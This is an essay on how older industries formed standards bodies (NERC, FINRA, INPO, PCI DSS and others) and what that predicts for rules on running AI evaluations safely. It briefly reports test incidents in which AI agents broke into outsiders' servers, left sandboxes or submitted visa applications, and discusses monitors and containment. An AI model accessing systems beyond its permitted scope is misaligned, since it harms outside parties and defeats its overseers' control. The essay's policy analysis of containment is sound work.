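FERC had been able to order a standard since 2005 but left the matter to voluntary action after 2011, so its inability to write standards doesn't explain the first ten years of this delay. Preparing a plant for rare cold costs money every year and may bring no benefit for a decade, which makes it easy to postpone. An owner whose plant freezes loses sales, but the families without heating bear the worst of the harm. NERC and FERC had the legal power to make owners prepare, but they didn't use it until more than 200 people had died.

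NERC (2025) credits better preparation with helping to avoid similar outages in more recent winter storms. This is plausible, but NERC is judging its own programme, and storms differ in severity.

### When the industry votes no

In February 2023, FERC ordered NERC to improve the cold-weather standard within a year. The industry rejected a revised draft, and Utility Dive reported that NERC's chair, Ken DeFontes, had warned that NERC was in danger of missing the deadline. NERC submitted a revised standard, EOP-012-2, on the day of the deadline. On 27 June 2024, FERC approved it and again ordered changes (FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024)).

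The next version, EOP-012-3, did worse. It needed 67% support but got 44.54% on its second ballot, about two points more than on its first. FERC's new deadline was 27 March 2025, so in January 2025 the board used Section 321.5 of NERC's rules, which lets it bypass the usual ballot, according to NERC's announcement. The board told the standards committee to work with NERC's staff and the industry on a draft that met FERC's demands, and to publish it for 45 days of comment. The board had bypassed the normal process before, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Invokes Section 321 Authority for Cold Weather Standard*.

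The companies that voted no may have had legitimate reasons. FERC had found parts of the earlier version unclear, and owners who face daily fines want to know exactly what a rule requires. But the ballot also let companies put off an expense that FERC had already decided they should bear. If the board had been unable to overrule them, the industry could have kept rejecting the better standard that FERC ordered.

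Engineers who run power stations in the cold know things that NERC's staff may not, but they have less reason to help with a draft if they expect the board to use the bypass and adopt it whatever they say. Frequent use of the bypass would also leave little of the self-regulation that Congress intended. In this case the board used it only after two ballots had failed and FERC's deadline was about ten weeks away. NERC then filed EOP-012-3 with FERC, describing it as clearer and more effective than the version it would replace, according to Utility Dive.

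## The bodies and pledges that exist or are planned for AI evaluations

When Congress made NERC's rules compulsory, NERC had decades of voluntary standards to build on. AI companies and governments have been writing shared guidance on evaluations for only a few years, and most of it covers what to test for. Under this guidance, for example, a company should check before release whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The incidents of 2026 showed that rules are also needed on how to run tests without harming outsiders.

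### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit supported by the industry. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum publishes guidance and helps its members share information about risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives general advice on testing, drawn from interviews and workshops with members' own experts. The Forum advises testers to consult specialists in the danger being tested, to examine the finished product as well as the bare model, and to ask the same question in several ways, because small changes in wording can produce very different results. It also advises them to measure, in many cases, how much a model adds to what anyone could find with a web search, and to publish some of their questions but keep the rest secret so that later models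 can't learn the answers. This advice makes results more accurate, but none of it would stop a model from attacking an outsider during a test. The Forum calls it "preliminary thinking" and describes no way to check whether members follow it.

The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* is also guidance on what to test for. It describes how testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking, autonomous behaviour and the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Foundational Security Practices*, also from the Forum, is meant to protect models from theft, loss and misuse. But in a high-risk evaluation, outsiders need protection from the model, and a company can keep thieves out while leaving its own AI agents a way to escape. In November 2026 the Forum added a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The scale has little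 bearing on tests in which staff have switched the safeguards off.

The Forum's most concrete arrangement is a voluntary information-sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe them, so outsiders can't judge how useful the agreement has been.

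The agreement covers harmful abilities that include hacking and autonomy, so it could cover a model's skill at breaking out of a sandbox. A contractor's wrong network setting fits less well because the fault is in the test, not the model. The information also goes only to members, and the Forum's list of participants does not include Irregular, whose settings were wrong, or Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered.

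The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which is formally notifying a public authority of an event that meets a defined threshold. It argues that near misses should usually be shared voluntarily, because overly broad reporting rules may give authorities more reports than they can use and lead companies to share less for fear of penalties. INPO's defenders make a similar case for confidentiality. But the warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 might have counted as near misses under this approach, which would have left OpenAI to decide whether to tell anyone else about them.

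The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, but victims need to know much sooner. A short first notice followed by a full report would meet both needs.

### A proposal for an AI version of FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. He took FINRA as his model. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* sets out the plan:

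- Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception.
- Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a pass could become compulsory for any frontier model in the American market, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published it openly.
- Independent members would hold a majority on the board. Hassabis suggested winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and other experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.
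- The body would answer to the US government and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for scarce experts and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He wanted the body to start work before the end of the year.

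The companies had a practical reason to want settled rules. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models.

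An independent majority on the board would be a good start. Moving from voluntary to compulsory testing would be harder, and Hassabis's body would need a law like the one behind FINRA to do it.

The proposal also deals almost entirely with what to test for. A review in the last month before release would not cover tests that a company runs on its own models earlier, such as the one in January 2026 that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The new body would itself run many large-scale hacking tests on the strongest models. AISI's experience shows that an independent tester with a public purpose can also put outsiders at risk, so the body would need its own rules for running tests safely from its first day.

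### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

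Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true, since officials may have listened to the two men. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

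That request was reasonable enough, since early agreement within the electricity industry had helped Congress act after the 2003 blackout. But the electricity companies had asked for a regulator with legal powers, while two of the most powerful AI companies had opposed one.

As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The incident-reporting rules could directly affect how companies run tests, and so could accreditation if auditors had to examine a company's test environments as well as its models.

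In September, the founders had left the most important questions open: what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules, who could join, and whether the Authority would test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the working group thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to add tests of their own, but nobody had settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

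The working group had considered well-known candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Some of the people on the list had not yet been approached.

The plan follows FINRA's form but lacks the two features that give FINRA most of its power: a law that makes firms join and an agency that reviews what it does. Without them, the Authority would be more like the American chemical association, unless a gatekeeper enforced its rules. Large customers, insurers or cloud computing companies might do this, but the published plans do not give any of them that role.

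The founders also face a dispute over whom the rules should cover. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though the rules could later cover a developer whose models became capable enough. The Authority would set that threshold. Some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to entry and that smaller competitors would have little say in the standards.

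Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the companies writing them, according to The Straits Times. His fear is realistic, because Nasdaq's market makers used their influence over the NASD's committees against smaller rivals. But leaving competitors out also has a drawback. A body that excluded Meta would have missed the Muse Spark 1.1 case, one of the incidents that made people want a standards body.

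A capability threshold may also suit release testing better than keeping tests safe. A somewhat weaker model with its filters off and an open internet connection can do more harm during a test than the strongest model in a sealed sandbox. It would make more sense to base rules for running tests on the access testers give the model.

The founders did not appear to have announced a launch by early December. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such a body would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public worry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also founded the Forum, which has produced guidance and an information-sharing agreement but no system of inspection.

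### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord on what Trump calls super intelligence. Trump has described the accord as "morally binding", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It is not legally binding, as the news site Semafor pointed out in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies that have signed are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia signed although their chief executives opposed a new regulator. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, have not signed.

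The accord contained four commitments without dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent committee of its board to review compliance.

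A company could meet these deadlines without changing how it runs a test, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. Each company hires its own auditor, as large merchants do under PCI DSS, and can write its own minimum standards, so the accord could produce six different sets of rules. The controls are supposed to monitor certain "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). If the definition includes internal hacking tests, the accord could become the first American arrangement to subject companies' test environments to an outside audit. If it covers only released models, the auditors might never look at the test environments.

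The accord has no stated penalties. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that oversees it. In October the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. Its first case came from an Anthropic test in which a model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections.

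Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair of the task force, is to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This is the closest that American officials have come to a rule on what happens when a test goes wrong. It is less clear what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident, since the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The government could improvise a response, as it did when it froze Anthropic's models, but companies can't easily plan for a penalty that nobody has defined. A system that reports only to the government would also not alert the victims, who may not know that a model has accessed their computers.

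At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". This could include the control of models under test. The other two subjects are risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, and risks from biology and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The task force has 120 days from that meeting (until about 12 February 2027) to work out how the government should handle AI.

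### Government tests and shared methods

The US government also runs a voluntary testing scheme, which began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can give national security agencies early access to their models for up to 30 days of review. The agencies cannot approve or block a release, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August the White House had completed a framework for testing how well models can hack. This was only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But each test under the framework creates another occasion on which a model might attack the wrong target.

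Governments cooperate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dates from 2024 and brings together public institutes from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance for outside testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives its four topics:

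1. How to define what a test should find out and choose suitable tasks.
2. How to make results from different testers comparable.
3. How to draw out a model's full abilities.
4. How to run the evaluation and track the results, with advice on logs and on fixing common faults.

These topics concern measurement. Good logs would help a tester find an incident that staff had missed. But as testers get better at drawing out a model's abilities, the model becomes more dangerous during testing, so advice on drawing out hacking skills should come with advice on containing them. The network plans further guidance with particular attention to agents, and the advice on containment would fit naturally there.

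### The few rules on running a test safely

AISI has done more than most to fill this gap, partly because it had an incident of its own. It published its three changes in October 2026, hoping other testers would find them useful. Later that month it began its wider work on best practice, after the prime minister promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable models securely. AISI argued that risks were now emerging while companies were still developing their models, which is a reason to have rules that apply long before the last 30 days.

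*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill. AISI therefore has a reason to avoid offending developers, although it did publish an account of its incident that was unflattering to both the models and itself.

AISI's software may have more influence than its advice. AISI offers other testers a playbook based on its two years of building testing systems, with links to the code that is public. It suggests that a lone researcher could adopt single parts of the playbook, while a new organisation could plan a whole testing platform from it. Safety non-profits already use AISI's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If a popular tool blocked internet access unless someone deliberately allowed it, testers would follow that rule without an inspector,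 much as companies follow the IETF's standards because their products depend on them. But shared software can spread a bad default just as easily, and AISI's own default was to allow access until its incident.

Live monitoring is harder to build into a standard. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2 December 2026) explains that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review before a mistake causes harm, but that many of the techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones may stop working as AI develops. A rule that merely required "monitoring" would allow a company to comply with a monitor that misses most attacks. A better rule would require testers to stage known violations, record how many the monitor catches, and repeat the exercise with each new model.

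The most direct guidance on the problem is *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. It is for organisations that test how well AI models can attack or defend computers. It focuses on tests like those that went wrong in 2026, in which a model can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, or in which staff have weakened or removed the safeguards.

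The Directorate tells testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool, permission or network connection. They should give the agent as few permissions as possible, with passwords and keys that expire quickly and that staff can cancel. They should rehearse an emergency shutdown so operators know they can isolate the system or stop the test. After an incident, they should fix the weakness and use what they learned to improve later tests. The Directorate also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. AISI's experiments with Mythos 5 support that warning.

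A requirement to rehearse shutdowns is particularly useful because an auditor can check it. The auditor could ask when the last rehearsal was and how long it took, or order one on the spot. But a shutdown procedure would have helped at OpenAI in June only if a rule had also specified when staff must use it.

The Australian publication is advice, mainly for the senior managers who authorise tests and answer for their risks. A company that ignored it would not lose a licence, a customer or a place on a list. The Directorate also has no authority over how OpenAI or Anthropic runs a test in California.

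## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven bodies. A rule counts as binding once it is required by law or contract, or for membership or market access.

| Body | Trigger | Who bears the harm | How a breach comes to light | Penalty | Gatekeeper | Public backstop | Years from trigger to binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | No disaster; networks needed common formats | The rule-breaker, if products fail to connect; other networks, if packets are forged | Failed connections; outside measurement | None | Usually none | None | Never binding |
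| Responsible Care | Public distrust, then Bhopal (1984) | Neighbours, workers, other companies' reputations | Self-assessment, later hired certifiers; government emissions data | Expulsion, hardly ever used | None | None for the code | About 1 in Canada and 5 in the US, for members only |
| PCI DSS | Overlapping rulebooks | Cardholders and the banks that issue cards | Hired assessors; investigators after a theft | Charges; loss of card payments | Card brands | No federal agency; laws in three states | No dated trigger; card contracts carried the rules |
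| Web certificates | False certificates, notably DigiNotar's (2011) | Website owners and visitors | Hired auditors; public logs | Removal from browsers' lists | Browser makers | None | About 5, from DigiNotar to compulsory logging for Symantec |
| INPO | Three Mile Island (1979) | Neighbours, the owner, every other operator | Visiting peers | Low grades; higher premiums | Jointly owned insurer | NRC | Under 1 to found INPO; its standards never became law |
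| FINRA | Crash of 1929 | Investors | Examinations, complaints, trading records | Fines, bans, expulsion | FINRA itself, by law | SEC | 10 to the first association; 54 to compulsory membership |
| NERC | Blackouts of 1965 and 2003 | Electricity users, often in other states | Self-reports, audits, blackouts | Fines | None | FERC | 42 from 1965; 4 from 2003 |

The last column depends heavily on which trigger is chosen, as NERC's two figures show. Even so, the card brands and browser makers could impose a rule as soon as they wanted one, whereas the stockbrokers and electricity companies had to wait for Congress.

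### Why a shared interest is not enough

Companies in all seven cases had some common interest, such as a good reputation or a working network. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interested members of a large group will not work for their common goal, even if they all agree on it, unless someone forces them or offers a separate reward to those who help.

Suppose ten equal companies can each spend $1 million on a precaution that is worth $5 million to the whole industry, or $500,000 to each company. If all ten do, each pays $1 million and gains $5 million. But each company is $500,000 better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. Now suppose one company is so large that it gets 30% of the benefit. Its own precaution brings it $1.5 million, so it will pay even if nobody else does.

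Small groups therefore manage some voluntary effort, though usually too little, and Olson noticed that their small members tend to exploit the large ones. Group size helps explain why INPO, whose members' chief executives fit into one room, got further than the IETF with thousands of network operators. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) says that the chemical companies with the most to lose from a bad shared reputation took the lead in creating Responsible Care.

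Potoski and Prakash compare voluntary environmental programmes to clubs. Many people can enjoy a golf course at once, but the club can keep non-members off it. Similarly, a programme offers its members a good name that outsiders can't use, and in return they follow its rules. Without audits, published results and penalties, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords", members will use the name and ignore the rules. Strict rules make the name more valuable but discourage companies from joining. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, consider this tension inherent in all clubs.

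Responsible Care had weak enforcement and failed to limit its main benefit to members. After it began, investors worried less that an accident at one company would hurt others, which helped non-members too. By contrast, the card brands offered lower transaction fees only to merchants that complied, and INPO's members get cheaper insurance for good grades.

A club also has to convince people that its rules will last. Potoski and Prakash point out that companies may fear stricter rules once leaving has become difficult, while the public may fear that the club will quietly relax its rules once people trust its name. Requiring a large majority for any change can reassure both. The CA/Browser Forum has such a requirement, but Apple still imposed shorter certificate lifetimes after the Forum had voted them down.

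### Disasters and threats of law

Standards bodies often seem to form after a disaster or under threat of law. INPO is the clearest example, since the operators founded it nine months after Three Mile Island. The stockbrokers organised after a crash and an Act of Congress, and the electricity companies founded NERC after the 1965 blackout. The chemical associations were responding to Bhopal and hoped to forestall regulation. Google's engineers developed public certificate logs after attacks like the one on DigiNotar.

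The IETF and PCI DSS are exceptions to this pattern. The IETF's engineers needed computers to communicate with one another, and the card brands wanted to replace several rulebooks with one. The brands published PCI DSS six months before the CardSystems theft became public. In some of the cases that do fit, the disaster strengthened an effort that had already begun. Electricity companies began writing operating guides three years before the 1965 blackout, and Canada's chemical association had a statement of principles five years before Bhopal.

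Disasters also often fail to produce binding rules. The New York blackout of 1977 led to a law that only let the government propose voluntary standards, and the Texas freeze of 2011 led to guidance that power station owners could ignore. The law that made NERC's standards binding passed after the 2003 blackout partly because the industry had already agreed on the wording. Politicians and executives will accept the burden of new rules only for a short time after a disaster, so it helps to have a draft ready.

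A code that companies write to avoid regulation may be an empty gesture. Potoski and Prakash accept that some programmes are, but argue that a programme's results matter more than its founders' motives, because programmes can become more serious over time. Responsible Care did become stricter when it introduced compulsory certification, although researchers have found little sign that this improved results.

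### Rules that pay the follower

In these cases, a rule seems to spread without outside pressure only when following it benefits the follower. Companies adopted the IETF standards that made their products work, but most networks neglected the filters that protect others. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, which cost companies money, but not pollution, which mostly harmed others. Nuclear operators had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns. Nasdaq dealers profited from wide spreads and kept them wide, and power station owners put off preparing for rare cold weather. Large merchants complied with PCI DSS after Visa offered money and lower fees. Most certificate authorities opposed shorter certificate lifetimes until their customers could renew automatically and Apple had shown that it could act alone.

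There are exceptions in both directions. Many networks lack even the incoming filter that would protect them, so a rule can benefit those who follow it and still not spread. Some networks filter forged outgoing packets although they gain little from it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, offer a reason for the second exception. In fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite found that for-profit owners often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted. When asked why, the owners said that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

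Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of companies would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75%, in his estimate as quoted by Ayres and Braithwaite, would probably obey as long as the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat. This is one official's impression, and the proportions surely vary with how much the rule costs to follow. But it suggests how a voluntary rule can start well and then fail. Conscientious companies adopt it first, and the majority lose interest when they see that nothing happens to companies that ignore it.

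### Who pays the auditor

PCI DSS provides the best evidence that audits miss serious failures when the audited company pays the auditor. Heartland, Hannaford and Target were all certified shortly before or after thieves broke in. DigiNotar's machines were in a terrible state even though a security company regularly tested and audited them, and paid audits of Symantec's partners missed much of what Ayer later found in public logs.

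But Symantec's own auditors did report serious faults in 2015, and the browser makers did not act on them. INPO is a more important exception, because its members pay for it and its inspectors still recognised the decline at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown. A nuclear operator can't replace INPO with a more lenient inspector, as a merchant can with a strict assessor. The inspectors' own employers would also suffer if an accident turned the public against nuclear power. So whether a company can choose its inspector may matter more than whether it pays for the inspection.

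Public money doesn't guarantee a better inspection either. The NRC missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and the SEC missed Madoff's fraud. NERC's audits before 2003 found problems, but nobody had to fix them. The IETF has no auditors, so its history provides no evidence either way. The studies of Responsible Care's certification measured average results, so they don't show whether certifiers missed particular dangers.

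Paid audits can still improve everyday performance. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires an outside audit, and 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had adopted it by 2010. Potoski and Prakash cite some evidence that it modestly reduces pollution and improves compliance with the law. Audits seem to be much worse at finding serious faults the company has hidden or doesn't know about. In the seven cases, people usually found such faults through sources the company did not control, such as public logs, recorded telephone calls or outside engineers working beside the operators.

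### Exclusion and the steps below it

Penalties seem to depend on someone being able to exclude a member from something it needs. Browser makers, card brands and FINRA can do this, and companies take them seriously. The IETF can't exclude anyone. The chemical associations could expel a company, but it could go on selling chemicals. In INPO's case, the insurer could in theory withdraw cover, but Peach Bottom's managers gave way only when the NRC closed the plant.

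NERC is the exception because disconnecting a large electricity company would cut off its customers. It relies instead on fines, which work because the law requires companies to pay them. The power to exclude is also less useful against a large company. Browser makers gave Symantec's customers 21 months to move, and Visa let merchants go on using Heartland.

Ayres and Braithwaite explain why a body that can only exclude is weak. A regulator whose one real power is to take a television station off the air can't use it for ordinary offences, and the station knows this. They recommend a pyramid of penalties. The regulator starts with persuasion and, if that fails, moves up through a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution and temporary suspension to permanent loss of the licence. It returns to persuasion when the company improves. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite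 likewise describes a regulator who speaks softly and carries sticks of many sizes.

Persuasion comes first partly because it is cheap. It also helps inspectors get information. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, mine safety managers took friendly inspectors aside and told them where to find hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. This supports INPO's preference for private conversation, but only if someone can use harsher methods when conversation fails. Persuasion works less well with a company that expects to meet the regulator only once, because the company has no goodwill to protect. Ayres and Braithwaite drew mainly on nursing homes and similar regulated businesses, so we can only infer that the pyramid would work for private standards bodies.

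The seven bodies differ in how many of these steps they have. The American chemical association could persuade members or expel them, with almost nothing in between. INPO can criticise and grade plants and raise their insurance costs, while the NRC can order a shutdown. Browser makers developed milder penalties over time. They required Symantec to log its certificates before they removed the company, and they let Entrust's existing certificates expire normally. FINRA has the fullest range of steps. But a regulator also has to be willing to use the stronger ones. NERC and FERC, for example, left cold-weather protection voluntary for a decade.

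### Capture, and two cases about abused standards

Capture can mean that members control what a rule requires, that they use the body to exclude rivals, or that inspectors depend on the companies they inspect. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

When members control a rule's content, they tend to leave out whatever would cost them most. The chemical codes set no emissions targets, and PCI DSS put most of the work on merchants while American banks kept issuing magnetic-stripe cards. Trustwave is the clearest example of a dependent inspector, because it could earn business through a company it was checking. The NASD had all three problems, since its market makers shaped trading rules, delayed applications from small competitors and influenced which disciplinary cases the staff could bring.

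Two American cases show how companies can exclude a rival through a standards body with a good reputation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel before the water gets dangerously low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. In early 1971, McDonnell & Miller, the dominant manufacturer of these devices, lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a small company whose device had a short time delay so that bubbling water would not trigger it.

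John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself. He avoided showing the reply to the full subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". An ASME employee signed it without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

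The reply's reasoning was wrong, because a device with a delay is safe if the manufacturer mounts it high enough. Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit delays. But ASME also confirmed the intent of its earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly. James's part in the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

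ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three, because customers had relied on its name. The majority reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees did. The dissenters pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and warned that it might stop answering them. Instead, ASME began publishing its answers, and in a few cases this exposed technical mistakes, which it then corrected.

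McDonnell & Miller only had to control an interpretation of the existing code, which attracts less attention than a new rule. In 1973 one of its executives recommended keeping James on, praising his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products".

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a vote that steel companies won at the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities turned into law. In 1980 one of the association's expert panels approved plastic tubing for electrical wires, which had previously run almost entirely through steel. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000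 in expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and it failed 394 to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, it would have passed 390 to 164 without them.

There was a scientific basis for the worry that plastic tubing might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury found that Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel tubing for wires, had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. Allied Tube had also broken none of the association's rules, but the jury still awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law would triple. The Supreme Court upheld Allied Tube's liability by seven votes to two and refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying. The majority held that companies may present evidence to a standards body but may not fill it with voters who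 share their financial interest. The association approved plastic tubing for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

Several of the seven bodies have defences against such a campaign. An IETF chair can disregard a hundred supporters who have no new argument. NERC averages the votes of different segments, so recruits to one segment can't outvote the rest, and the CA/Browser Forum counts certificate authorities and browser makers separately. These methods would not have stopped Hardin, because nobody voted on his letter. ASME's decision to publish its interpretations was a better remedy for cases like his.

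Competition law gives an excluded rival a reason to sue, but it does much less for people harmed by a weak rule that every member likes. It can also make a standards body hesitate to punish anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Allied Tube* that companies face closer scrutiny when they jointly enforce a private standard than when they merely agree on one. The government still relies on the case. *Statement of Interest of the United States*, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in a lawsuit against egg producers, quotes the Court's warning that members of trade associations often have reasons to restrain competition.

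### The limits of seven cases

Seven cases are too few to separate one cause from another. FINRA and NERC both have compulsory rules, fines and a federal agency overseeing them, so we can't tell from their histories which of these matters most. The cases are also not fully independent, because NERC modelled its proposed law on the SEC's supervision of stockbrokers. Anyone who searches seven histories for long enough will find some pattern that fits most of them, so a shared pattern may be a coincidence.

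The choice of cases may also mislead. These bodies are well known, often because something went wrong, and the failures led to court records and official inquiries. An assessor who found a dangerous fault in time and persuaded a merchant to fix it would probably have left no public record. The cases are therefore better evidence of how audits fail than of how often they fail.

The cases include only standards bodies that formed. Some industries must have had a disaster, discussed common rules and given up, but nobody has a list of them. Without one, we cannot tell how likely a disaster is to produce a standards body, even if most standards bodies follow disasters. Potoski and Prakash call it a puzzle that voluntary programmes have emerged in some sectors and not in others. They add that most studies cover one programme in one country, and that it is hard to establish what companies would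 have done without the programme.

The evidence is strongest for Responsible Care because researchers could compare members with non-members. INPO and FINRA have no comparable non-members, so any estimate of their effect rests largely on judgement.

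## What the pattern predicts for an AI evaluation protocol, clause by clause

The history of older industries suggests that, without enforcement, AI testers will probably follow the rules that benefit them and neglect many that mostly protect outsiders, especially if outsiders can't see a breach. No company or standards body has adopted the six clauses below in this form, but several details come from the practices Anthropic set out for its outside testers in August 2026.

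1. Network isolation: testers run every high-risk evaluation in a sandbox without internet access and try to break out of it before the tests begin. If a test needs the internet, they open only named sites.
2. Live monitoring: a person or program watches every run and can block an action before it takes effect.
3. Approval before a run: a senior employee outside the testing team approves the targets, the model's tools and any safeguards that staff will switch off.
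4. Contractors' duties: outside firms accept the same rules by contract, and the contract names who checks each setting.
5. Incident reporting: within 24 hours of discovering that a model has entered someone's systems, the tester tells the owner. Other testers hear within a week, including about near misses, and the public within 30 days.
6. Duty to stop: if a model leaves its permitted area, staff halt that test and all similar ones. Only someone outside the team may restart them.

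In the table, "high" means that testers would follow the clause in more than three quarters of high-risk evaluations, and "low" means in fewer than a third. These ratings are judgements based on the seven histories, not measurements.

| Clause | Who pays | Who benefits most | Could an outsider see a breach? | Closest historical case | Predicted compliance without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
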